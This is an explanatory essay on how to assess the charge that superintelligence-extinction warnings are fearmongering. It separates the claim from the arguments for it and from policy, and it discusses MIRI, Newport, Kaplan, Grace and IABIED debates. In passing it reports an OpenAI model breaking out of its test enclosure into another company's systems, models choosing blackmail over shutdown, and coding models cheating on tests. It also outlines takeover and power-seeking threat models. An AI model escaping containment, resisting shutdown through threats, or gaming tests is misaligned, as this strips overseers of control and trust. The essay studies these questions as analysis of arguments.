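# Dismissing superintelligence risk as fearmongering: how to judge the charge and the claim behind it

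## What the fearmongering charge says and what the reply says

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Many researchers, including some employed by those companies, believe the extinction claim, which is that a superintelligence would have a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. Critics have long dismissed this claim with the fearmongering charge, which is that it spreads fear without reasoned support. People who take the danger seriously usually reply that a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are poor.

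The reply is logically correct, but it establishes less than it seems to. How much less depends on what the extinction claim is and which of several complaints the critic is making.

### The extinction claim in outline

Writers differ on how high to set the bar for superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a position statement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a strict version: an AI counts only if it substantially surpasses people at everything, economic, scientific and military work included. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, compare the machine with an organisation instead, and reserve the word for systems more capable than large groups of humans working together. The argument for extinction runs the same way on either definition:

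1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It pursues goals, in the sense that it keeps steering events toward particular outcomes.
3. The goals are the wrong ones: its makers did not intend them, and human survival is no part of them.
4. Humans cannot stop it.

The main evidence that superintelligence could be built is a trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, to get a roughly tenfold yearly increase in the computing power effectively available to AI. Ten more years of that would mean a factor of ten billion. They do not conclude that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date. They write that progress could equally run into the limits of present methods by the end of the decade, and that it is hard to know how much the extra computing will improve AI's abilities. MIRI's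 researchers add that nothing marks the human level as a natural stopping point. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days.

The step about goals doesn't require the machine to have feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires in the human sense but still changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. AI companies want systems that can finish long, messy tasks, which require that sort of persistence.

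An AI could end up with the wrong goals because engineers do not write a modern AI's aims into it line by line. They train a network until its behaviour looks right, but a network with the wrong aims can also behave that way. Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. MIRI's researchers draw a parallel with evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who crave sugar and fat. That craving once led people to good food and now leads them to junk food. The researchers concede that training is much less random than natural selection, so the parallel is loose.

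The last step is that machines with very different goals would need some of the same means, just as drivers bound for different towns all need fuel. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and president, argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that many of the same dangerous strategies would be useful to such machines, including staying switched on and gathering resources. A machine like this would be indifferent to people rather than malicious, and they would be in its way. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this the problem of power-seeking in their review *Artificial Intelligence*. They present it as an argument that works under certain assumptions, which is the right way to treat it.

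Strictly speaking, the extinction claim is only about what a superintelligence would do if somebody built one. Adding the prediction that somebody will build one turns it into a forecast. A critic who showed that superintelligence is a century away would refute the forecast but not the original claim.

### The charge from 2016 to 2026

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, made an early and very funny version of the charge in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he posted online as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He was criticising a book of the same name by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had made the case for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI redesigns itself faster than people can follow. Ceglowski set out six premises that the case needs and readily granted some of them: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, and no law of physics caps intelligence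 at the human level. But he objected that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could maximise it. He also argued that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. The smartest person Ceglowski had ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, so he questioned why a clever machine should be ambitious.

All of this engages with the arguments, which Ceglowski called the inside view. He paired it with an outside view, which ignores the content of an argument and considers who is making it and how. Suppose that visitors in robes come to the door and argue that a UFO is on its way. A sensible householder might not find a flaw in their argument and still decline to join them. Ceglowski told his audience that, seen from outside, belief in superintelligence is a form of religion, with an urgent deadline and the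 usual need for money.

Ceglowski opens the talk with more sympathy for worriers than he shows in the rest of it. In 1945 physicists wondered whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern. The physicists did the calculation, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. By his own account, nobody understands minds that well, and he likens the present theory of mind to alchemy. So nobody can calculate a margin of safety for superintelligence, and it is hard to see how that ignorance supports a confident dismissal.

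*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects the labels that critics have used against people who worry about AI, including "fearmongers", "technopanic" and several others from Ceglowski's talk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is himself one of those who warn about AI, and he calls the most dismissive critics "deniers", by analogy with climate change deniers. His list of the critics' objections, sorted into six categories, is still useful, if only because so few of them have anything to do with fear. Most are claims that can be debated on their merits, such as that superintelligence is too far off to matter now, that people can always turn it off, or that something else is more important.

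O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, brought the complaint to a policy audience at the Carnegie Endowment. In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, challenged the assumption that superintelligence will be built. He asked readers to imagine a bioethics conference at which a speaker spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects to clone one, and Newport thought that Yudkowsky, in a long interview about the dangers of superintelligence, had never answered the equivalent question. That question still stands, but part of Newport's supporting case is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to get beyond simple demonstrations, whereas Genewein and colleagues could cite a 2026 case in which AI was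 used to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

In the summer of 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, attacked a proposal to ban superintelligence by treaty in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Then, on 8 September, an engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. (MIRI's leaders say upward of 90%, but their figure has no deadline and assumes that governments do not step in, so the two are not estimates of the same thing.) Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric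 deranged. More critics followed within weeks, and by late November they included the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

### Four complaints that run together

What sounds like one charge in these writers is at least four, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

The simplest complaint is that the arguments are bad. The day after his first reply to Anthropic's staff, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the idea that AI will program ever better AI is "a rhetorical crutch", a way to discuss the danger without engaging with the technical details. He disputes the step about building superintelligence, while Kaplan mostly disputes the step about its goals. Kaplan argues that computers have only the goals people give them, and that a superintelligence would sit and wait for instructions.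 Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He objects to the last step, because he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every last human. The three need not agree with one another, because an argument in four steps fails if any one step fails.

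Marcus's objection is a fair demand for a missing piece of the argument, but Kaplan's case against runaway self-improvement is weaker. He argues that improvement always levels off, just as a programmer can cut a browser's waiting time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but can never deliver the page before the user asks for it. No doubt improvement does level off, but the extinction claim requires only that it do so well above the human level, and even Ceglowski saw no reason to think that people are anywhere near the limit. Kaplan also cites a test in which an OpenAI model broke out of its enclosure and into another company's systems, and he finds it reassuring that the model then finished its assigned task and reported back. But the extinction argument doesn't require a machine to invent its own wrong goals, because it also applies to a machine that treats people as obstacles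 to an assigned task.

A second complaint is that those who warn of the risk have an interest in being believed. Kaplan, discussing reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was at or near superintelligence, said the company stood to "ride this rocket of free PR" to a stock market listing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Newport, another critic, thinks instead that the companies believe what they say, and that they are acting outside their market interest in chasing superintelligence, out of something like religious conviction.

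Critics also object to tone. Kaplan uses the phrase "terrifying fantasy" in Persuasion, and Marcus uses similar ones. This complaint can be separate from any view about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the dangers of AI seriously enough to have written a long essay on them, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but in it he objects to "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024.

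The last of the four complaints, that there is no evidence, bears most directly on whether the extinction claim is true. Kaplan ends his essay by accusing his opponents of making their claim "without evidence". Ceglowski had said much the same a decade earlier on Idle Words, where he compared AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. "No evidence" can mean that nothing supports the claim or only that nothing settles it, and a critic may be right that the claim is unsettled but wrong that nothing supports it.

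Kaplan makes all four complaints in a single essay without marking where he moves from one to the next. There is nothing wrong with that, but the stock reply addresses only the inference from a bad argument to a false conclusion. It doesn't answer the complaint about evidence.

### The reply in logical form

An argument is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

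An everyday example shows two ways an argument can fail. On a Sunday morning, a man tells his neighbour that the bakery is shut, because every shop on the street shuts on Sundays and the bakery is on the street. The argument is valid, but the neighbour bought aspirin at the pharmacy on the same street last Sunday, so the first premise is false and the argument is unsound. The man then argues that shops that are shut have their lights off, and the bakery's lights are off, so it is shut. These premises may well be true, but the argument is invalid, because an open bakery can have a power cut.

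Now suppose the neighbour concludes that the bakery is open. That is the mistake known as argument from fallacy, inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad. Both of the man's arguments were bad, and the baker may still be away on holiday. Textbooks give the mistake this form:

> If P, then Q.
> P is a bad argument.
> Therefore, Q is false.

The wording is a little loose, since P has to be a statement in the first line and is an argument in the second. It comes right if P stands for the statement that the argument is sound:

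> If this argument is sound, its conclusion is true.
> This argument is not sound.
> Therefore, its conclusion is false.

The first line holds for every argument because of what "sound" means. The critic has shown the second. The third does not follow from them. Logicians call this error denying the antecedent, which is inferring "not Q" from "if P, then Q" and "not P". The pattern is invalid because, when P is false and Q is true, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. This is the case with the man who reasons badly about a bakery that happens to be shut.

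If Newport is right that talk of self-improving AI is a crutch, any argument that relies on self-improvement fails, but that doesn't show the extinction claim is false. Other arguments may or may not support it.

The reply shows only that the conclusion can still be true if one argument for it fails. The same holds for a great many statements, including the one about the UFO, so the reply gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. A person who answers the critic with "that is a fallacy, so the danger is real" has made the neighbour's mistake in the other direction.

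The reply also applies only if the critic actually drew the bad inference. If the neighbour had said only "you haven't shown me that it's shut", he would have made no mistake. Much of what critics write is like this. In his dinosaur passage, Newport asks for a reason to expect the animal and declines to plan fences until he gets one. Accusing him of arguing from fallacy would answer something he did not write. A critic who offers only the word "fearmongering" does commit a fault, but a slightly different one, which the philosopher William Lycan calls the "fallacy fallacy": calling a view fallacious without trying to show an error of reasoning in it.

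### Unproven, improbable and false

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from using "unproven", "improbable" and "false" interchangeably. A statement is unproven if nobody has given conclusive support for it, improbable if it is unlikely to be true given everything known, and false if it is not so. When the man's arguments fail, "the bakery is shut" becomes unproven, but in a town where most bakeries shut on Sundays it is still quite probable and may well be true.

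Newport's follow-up piece takes all three positions within a few lines. The title calls superintelligence a fairy tale, which means it is false. Below it he writes "We don't even know if they're possible", which means it is unproven. A sentence later he adds that superintelligent machines, if they are possible, are many key innovations away, which would make them improbable in the near future. These positions need different support. His point that nobody knows how to build such a machine supports "unproven" well and "improbable soon" to some degree, but it doesn't support "fairy tale" at all. Marcus is more careful with his headline, which denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

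People on the warning side make the opposite mistake. Genewein and colleagues make the modest, defensible claim that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", but something that nobody can rule out may still be very unlikely. Newport complains that after ChatGPT appeared, people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came began asking what would happen *when* it came. He has a point where they made that shift without a new argument.

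A credence is how probable a person thinks a statement is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior is their credence before they see new evidence, and the posterior is their credence after. Someone who calls a statement false has a credence at or near 0, and someone who calls it improbable has a low one, but calling it unproven doesn't specify a credence.

A commenter under the dinosaur post objected that there is no proof that superintelligence will happen. Another reader, who works on the safety of superintelligence and shares Newport's doubts about language models, agreed that there is none, so the two were not disagreeing about proof. The reader replied that nobody can prove a space heater beside the curtains will start a fire, but people sensibly move it anyway. The reader put the probability of superintelligence within twenty years at about 0.5 and thought anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seemed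 reasonable.

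## Separating the conclusion from the argument and the policy

Disputes about superintelligence often fail to separate a claim from the argument someone makes for it, or from the decision about what to do. A person can decide to move a space heater away from the curtains without deciding whether there would have been a fire. Much of the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, missed both distinctions.

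Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, lists the book's three parts in *Book Review*: the basic case that AI is dangerous, a story about one way disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do. *IABIED* (2025), an index page on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, quotes the book's thesis in full. The thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This is narrower than the title because it doesn't cover a superintelligence built on quite different science.

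### Three propositions about one book

The author of a LessWrong post, *The statement “IABIED” is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (the initials are the book's), complained that critics were treating three propositions as a package:

1. The book's arguments are sound.
2. The title is true.
3. The shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is the right policy.

Each argument is sound or unsound on its own, so checking the first proposition means assessing the book's arguments one at a time, and the result may well be mixed. The post's author asks for arguments that are "valid and persuasive", which is a slightly different test, because an argument's soundness doesn't determine whether it persuades people.

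The title makes a claim about machines, which is true if any superintelligence that people build with something like today's methods would kill everyone. Whether it is true doesn't depend on anything Yudkowsky and Soares have written. The title is also a stronger claim than the extinction claim, which requires only a substantial chance of extinction. A reader who puts that chance at 30% thinks that the title is probably false and that the extinction claim is true.

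One commenter under the post held roughly this view, firmly rejecting the title while considering the scenario behind it lethal. The commenter would put the chance of doom at maybe 80% if somebody built a colossal superintelligence that pursued even its smallest desires as far as possible, but saw no appreciable chance that modern methods would produce one.

The shutdown is a policy, so it is right only if it would lead to better results than the alternatives, taking into account its downsides and its chance of failing. In *The Problem*, MIRI proposes an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what people need to build it. The most urgent part is an "off switch", which would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance on how to stop it. Whether the ban would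 do better than the alternatives depends mostly on governments and economies, and the title implies nothing about either.

So whether someone believes the title's claim doesn't settle whether they should support a shutdown. The post's author argues that nobody needs to be certain of the claim to want a shutdown. That is correct, though it is hard to say how small a chance would be enough. A commenter pointed out that one can also accept the claim and reject the shutdown, if present methods are unlikely to lead to superintelligence and the effort would do more good elsewhere. MIRI's researchers hope that even people who think the claim is nonsense will want an off switch. They suggest it would help with smaller mishaps, such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a public health emergency.

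The post also criticizes people who call the shutdown "unrealistic" and suggests they may be confusing what is feasible with what is desirable. Some surely are. But governments can only *try* to impose a worldwide ban, and a failed attempt has consequences too. MIRI itself says American oversight mirrored by a few close allies would not be enough. If a partial ban does little good, the chance of ending up with one counts against the proposal, and critics who raise that chance are not confusing feasibility with desirability.

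Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, judged the argument, the conclusion and the policy separately in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He called the first two parts the best available explanation, for a general audience, of the basic case for misalignment risk. He was still not persuaded of the thesis, because he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to address crucial counterarguments. He thought the last part, on what to do, was "pretty bad", but he would happily recommend the book. Classifying his review as "for" or "against" would leave out most of its content. In *The title is reasonable*, the LessWrong writer Raemon made a different distinction, defending the book's title while conceding that Yudkowsky and Soares have habits of reasoning and discussion that are worth complaining about.

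### Whether the title could survive the failure of 95% of the arguments

After separating the propositions, the LessWrong post goes further and claims that the title would still hold "even if >95% of their specific arguments are incorrect". It argues that the danger does not rest on any single argument, because humanity has to solve a set of hard, varied and independent problems at once and under time pressure.

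This is partly right. If each argument identifies a separate problem, and one unsolved problem is enough to kill everyone, then refuting most of the arguments does not show that we are safe. But it can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are twenty such problems, each with an independent 90% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of disaster is about 88%. If nineteen of the problems turn out not to exist, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. That would still be an appalling risk, and enough for the extinction claim, but it is too low to sum up as "everyone dies".

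Even this is generous, because it treats every argument as a separate route to disaster. Many of the arguments support just one of four steps, all of which are needed to reach extinction. If all the arguments that humans could not stop the machine were to fail, good arguments for the other three steps could not compensate.

Commenters quickly saw the problem. One believed the title was largely true, but was even more confident that it would be false if over 95% of the arguments were wrong. The commenter asked whether the author had really gone through at least fifty of them and imagined a world in which no more than two were correct. This commenter thought the title would be in serious doubt if even half of the arguments failed, because the world would then have to be very different from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

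The commenter is right, as the bakery example shows. Spotting the man's invalid inference from the dark windows tells his neighbour nothing about whether the bakery is open. But learning that his premise about Sunday closing was false tells the neighbour something about the street, and makes it a little more likely that the bakery is open. Much of the case for the title consists of premises like that one, whose falsity would be evidence against the conclusion. For example, MIRI's *The Problem* says that developers have no reliable way to spot early warning signs and little ability to shape an AI's goals precisely. If those premises are false, developers can do both, and humanity is at least somewhat better off than MIRI thinks.

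Another commenter objected that if the danger is real and the book argues for it badly, the book deserves almost any amount of criticism. The commenter was sceptical of the thesis and expected to be even harsher on the book if less sceptical. That seems right, since the people who most need a warning to be convincing are the ones who believe it. The harshness of a review is therefore a poor guide to whether the reviewer accepts the claim in the book's title. The post's author was surprised by the amount of pushback on LessWrong, but some of it may have come from people who agreed about the danger.

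The post's claim was about whether the book's title would be true. A commenter objected that no argument can be wrong about every claim of fact and still convince sceptics, because sceptics don't believe that they are the ones who have the facts wrong. That is no doubt right, but it is about whether the book can persuade, so it doesn't answer the post's claim.

All this undermines the 95% figure but not the threefold split. The post's author also asks critics who conclude from bad arguments that the title is false, or that the policy is bad, to explain the connection. That request is worth adopting and doesn't depend on the figure. A critic might say that the arguments are so flawed that the probability of the title being true falls below some threshold, or that the shutdown would have such serious downsides that only near-certainty could justify it. Either might be correct, but readers can't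 assess the critic's reasoning until the critic picks one.

### Writing a dismissal out as premises

The connection between the premises and the conclusion is easier to spell out on paper. A reader can write the conclusion as a full sentence, list the premises the speaker stated, and add any others the conclusion needs, marking them as additions. The reader can then check what each line is about, because a common failure is for the premises and the conclusion to be about different things.

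Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, did this on a large scale with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. Two language models each extracted the premises and conclusions from 463 transcripts independently, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. In their December 2025 analysis, nearly 96% of the chains of reasoning needed at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. Having to fill such gaps is therefore normal and doesn't count against either side.

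One of the speakers is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who dismissed the risk outright. Slightly condensed, his reconstructed argument runs as follows:

1. Arguments that AI threatens human existence make no testable predictions. (Stated)
2. Claims without testable predictions are religious speculation and not science. (Stated)
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. (Stated)
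4. It is an extraordinary claim that AI will destroy humanity. (Added)
5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course. (Stated)
6. An argument that contradicts itself is not sound science. (Added)
7. Arguments that are both untestable and self-contradictory are unfounded speculation. (Added)
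8. Therefore, the arguments are unfounded speculation and no legitimate scientific concern. (Conclusion)

The added lines are the models' best guess at what Andreessen would need, and he might not agree with all of them. Truong and colleagues also say they describe their speakers' reasoning and do not judge whether it is sound.

Suppose that every premise is true. Then the arguments are unfounded speculation, and Andreessen has his conclusion, or most of it. (A worry can be legitimate before anybody has a founded argument for it. The physicists who first wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere had good reason to ask before anyone had done the calculation.) But the conclusion is about the arguments. To reach "AI will not destroy humanity", somebody has to add a line that connects the two, and the obvious candidate is:

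> Whatever unfounded speculation predicts does not happen.

A claim can be unfounded and still be true. People who bet on a horse because they like its name have no good reason to expect it to win, but sometimes it does.

A better candidate would be that if the danger were real, somebody would have produced a well-founded case by now. That could be true, but supporting it would require showing that people have looked hard enough and that good evidence could exist before anyone has built a superintelligence. Even then, it would show only that the danger is improbable.

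Lines 3 and 4 address the claim itself without settling it. If the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary thing to expect, a sensible person starts with a low credence and keeps it low until the evidence arrives. But "extraordinary" here can only mean something like "very unlikely on the face of it", and the two sides disagree about whether the claim is unlikely. MIRI's researchers think extinction is the *default* result of building superintelligence with present methods. Andreessen may be right that it isn't, but line 4, one of the lines he left unsaid, states his position without supporting it.

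Line 5 needs more care, because a contradiction does make a claim false when it is in the claim itself, as in a warning that a married bachelor will visit. The contradiction Andreessen describes is in a particular story about how disaster comes about, in which a machine of enormous ability foolishly carries out a badly worded instruction. The extinction claim doesn't mention badly worded instructions, and MIRI's version of the argument doesn't depend on them. In *The Problem*, an AI may understand perfectly well what its developers want, and give the right answers on an ethics test, without sharing their values. MIRI's researchers even say that developers are nowhere near being able to cause a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they cannot reliably give an AI any particular goal in the first place. Andreessen's objection may work against the story about badly worded instructions,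 but it doesn't refute MIRI's version.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, another of the podcast's guests, dismissed the risk on different grounds. In the reconstruction by Truong and colleagues, he argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, that people will add safeguards at each stage, as engineers did over decades with jet engines, and that if some AIs go rogue, others can help to fight them. These premises are about the machines and the people who build them, and if they are true, extinction is unlikely. LeCun may be wrong on every point, but his premises are relevant to how dangerous superintelligence is, unlike most of Andreessen's.

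When Truong and colleagues compared LeCun with Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, they traced the disagreement to questions that people could study: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AIs could contain bad ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures holds when there is no second chance. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed on more basic questions, namely whether the arguments make any testable claims and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent.

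### Finding one faulty step

When an argument is written out in steps, a critic can reject one step and leave the conclusion open. *MIRI's “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, another forum post, is a good example.

The paper opens with an absurd inference about how many children a stranger has. The number is a non-negative whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are greater than a million. So the stranger very probably has more than a million children.

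Each statement before the conclusion is correct. The trouble is that the author knew something specific, that this was a count of someone's children, and replaced it with something vague that follows from it. Call the specific information X, the vaguer information Y and the outcome A. The aim is to find P(A | X), the probability of A given X. Because X implies Y, adding Y to X changes nothing:

> P(A | X and Y) = P(A | X)

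Diagnostic dilution is the mistake of working out P(A | Y) and offering it as the answer when we know something more specific than Y. It is sometimes harmless. If Bob is a practising doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe Ozempic. But if Bob is a vet, he can also prescribe medicines, and the same reasoning goes wrong because it ignores what we know about his job.

The paper then applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums by itself. Such a machine would show plenty of goal-directed behaviour, such as coping with unreliable suppliers, negotiating over planning permission and deciding whether to spend money on the stands or on a statue out front. All of this follows from imagining the work. The next step in the argument is that systems with goals often seek to eliminate agents that threaten those goals, so the stadium builder probably will too. But imagining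 the work in more detail does not reveal any point at which building a stadium requires eliminating anybody. That conclusion comes from thinking about goal-directed agents in general rather than about building a stadium.

The author admits that this is a caricature of MIRI's *The Problem*. The original starts with a modest definition of goal-oriented behaviour, which requires only that an AI persistently change the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. A few paragraphs later, it says that anything that might interfere with the goal is "liable to be treated as a threat". It then argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and compares humanity's position to drawing lottery tickets that are mostly losers. This is uncomfortably close to the caricature's example of the million children, because AI companies do not draw goals at random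 from all possible goals, just as parents do not draw the size of their family from all the numbers a computer can store.

MIRI's partial answer is that a network with the wrong aims can also behave well in training. If so, knowing how a company trained its AI narrows down the AI's possible goals less than one would hope. That would repair part of the argument, but the argument would then depend on the evidence about training, and the lottery-ticket example would add nothing.

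The critic also considers ways to repair the argument. A stadium builder that worked under constant attack might well need to eliminate threats, and people do talk about using AI in war. Or a clever enough AI with some goal-directed habits might pick up the rest by generalising from its training tasks. The critic doubts this, because a company could build the stadium AI as a team of specialist systems with a long record on smaller jobs, or could train it in a realistic simulation. Neither method seems to leave much room for unexpected new goals. The critic grants that some experiments gave weak evidence the other way, since models told to put their goal above everything else often chose blackmail over being shut down. But the coding models of the time cheated on tests and, in the critic's experience, never tried to talk a user into setting an easier task. That last observation now looks dated,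 because the OpenAI model that Kaplan described, which broke out of its enclosure and then finished its assigned task, looks more like what the generalisation theory would predict.

Several commenters replied that a stadium was too easy an example, because people already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, which they could not do for a plan to eliminate all diseases. Another pointed out that an AI with a slightly wrong goal, to build stadiums whether or not it was legal, might threaten the mayor to get a permit. An AI with the open-ended goal of maximising a stadium's income might find reasons to take over the economy. The author answered that these replies assumed a dangerous goal, when the premise was only that the AI *builds* stadiums. The dispute was about whether such a machine would reason as if it were single-mindedly pursuing a goal.

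The best reply was mathematical. Suppose that nearly all goal-directed systems are dangerous, and that systems that do long and complicated jobs are mostly safe. Then the systems that do long jobs can make up only a small part of the goal-directed ones:

> P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

If 5% of goal-directed systems are safe and 90% of systems that do long jobs are safe, the second group can be at most 0.05 divided by 0.9, or about one eighteenth, of the first. Otherwise, the safe systems that do long jobs would alone make up more than 5% of goal-directed systems. The commenter thought this was implausible, because machines that do long jobs are the standard example of goal-directed systems. The author replied that any particular useful behaviour is rare among all the agents one can imagine, so one should expect a small fraction.

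They did not settle the dispute, but they narrowed it from whether MIRI's argument is invalid to whether the machines companies would actually build for long jobs are typical of the agents MIRI's researchers have in mind. The critic never concluded that superintelligence would be safe, and accepted in the post that there may be technical reasons why MIRI's conclusion is correct. The critic insisted only that an argument including those reasons would be different from the one MIRI published.

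People who believe in the danger can examine their own arguments this way too. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* lays out the case for disaster as a series of premises. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) The paper notes that, for the argument to work, AIs with different goals must favour some of the same means, and those means must be catastrophic. The stadium example challenges the second requirement.

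A critic can also narrow an objection to a single premise after being challenged. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, reviewed the book unfavourably, and LessWrong published a long rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the comments, Collier conceded that one of her formulations was too extreme, but she still objected that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical jump between the first AGI and the systems before it. This objection is better than the one it replaced because a defender can either argue for the jump or show that the scenario works without it.

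It also leaves open how much the premise matters. A commenter under MIRI's essay considered a scenario in which people work with nearly human AI for three years before it becomes obviously superintelligent. The commenter thought this would make the question much more complicated and takeover about three times less likely. A reader who started at MIRI's 90% and accepted that factor would end up at 30%, so the objection would have succeeded without refuting the extinction claim.

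### The famous version and the strongest one

A critic who wants to examine the extinction claim has to pick a version of the argument, and the most famous one is usually the easiest to find. There are legitimate reasons to choose it. The bestseller is the version voters and politicians are most likely to have come across, and mistakes in a widely read book do more harm than mistakes on a forum. It is the right target for a critic asking whether the book deserves its influence. But to judge whether the claim is true, the critic needs the strongest version available, because refuting a weak version does not refute the others.

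Defenders can unfairly deflect any objection by pointing to another essay that supposedly answers it, and no critic can read them all. A fair rule is that the defender names one version of the argument and sticks to it, and the critic states that version in terms the defender would accept before attacking it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, did the stating and the attacking herself. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins by setting out the case for existential risk in three steps, with the reasons people give for each:

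1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, among other reasons because goal-directed systems are useful and people will pay for them.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly gathering power.

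Grace lists the gaps only after that, and she says at the start that a gap may be fillable and that she might even expect someone to fill it. For each gap, she also describes what the world might look like if it matters. A critic who says "you haven't shown that AIs will be goal-directed" has found a missing premise. Grace also describes a future in which AIs run traffic systems and try to make Walmart profitable, plan ahead and study the market, but show no interest in taking over the universe. Readers can ask how likely that future is and, later, whether it is arriving.

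That example comes from her objection to the first step. She argues that goal-directedness is dangerous when a system always does whatever will most increase some quantity, because it then has a reason to control everything that might help. But a machine could be useful without working this way. A robot that followed an enormous list of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house reliably and never look for a new way to get houses tidied. And if all-out maximisers do tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to prefer something milder. The stadium builder example makes a similar point several years later, but without the part about customers.

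Grace objects to the second step that an AI's values may not need to be perfect. People's values differ too, and most people would not regard a future governed by someone else's values as equivalent to extinction. What matters, then, is how close an AI's values must be to ours, and she is somewhat reassured by how well machines learn from examples. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose is also badly wrong, yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs rarely leave out the nose. She acknowledges that if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the right values, its real values could be almost anything. That possibility is central to MIRI's case, so the strength of her reply depends on the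 reasons for thinking it won't happen.

Grace's objection to the third step is stronger against some versions of the argument than others. She argues that humans are powerful mostly because they share and store up discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. So we should not expect an AI a little cleverer than any human to out-invent a whole society. This is a strong objection to the case as Grace states it, because by "superhuman" she means *somewhat* more capable than the most capable person. MIRI's researchers ask the reader to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people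 do. They admit that experiments would slow this nation down, but the example of von Neumann has much less force against it because it would be a society in its own right.

One of the futures in Grace's list has become less plausible. She imagined an economy in which most demand was for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn one thing into another on request and don't try to bring anything about. AI companies have since put enormous effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. That doesn't show that the agents are maximisers, so the gap in the argument remains, but it is narrower. If Grace had only called the argument "speculative", this development could not have weakened her objection, because she would not have committed herself to anything.

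### How to tell when the separation has failed

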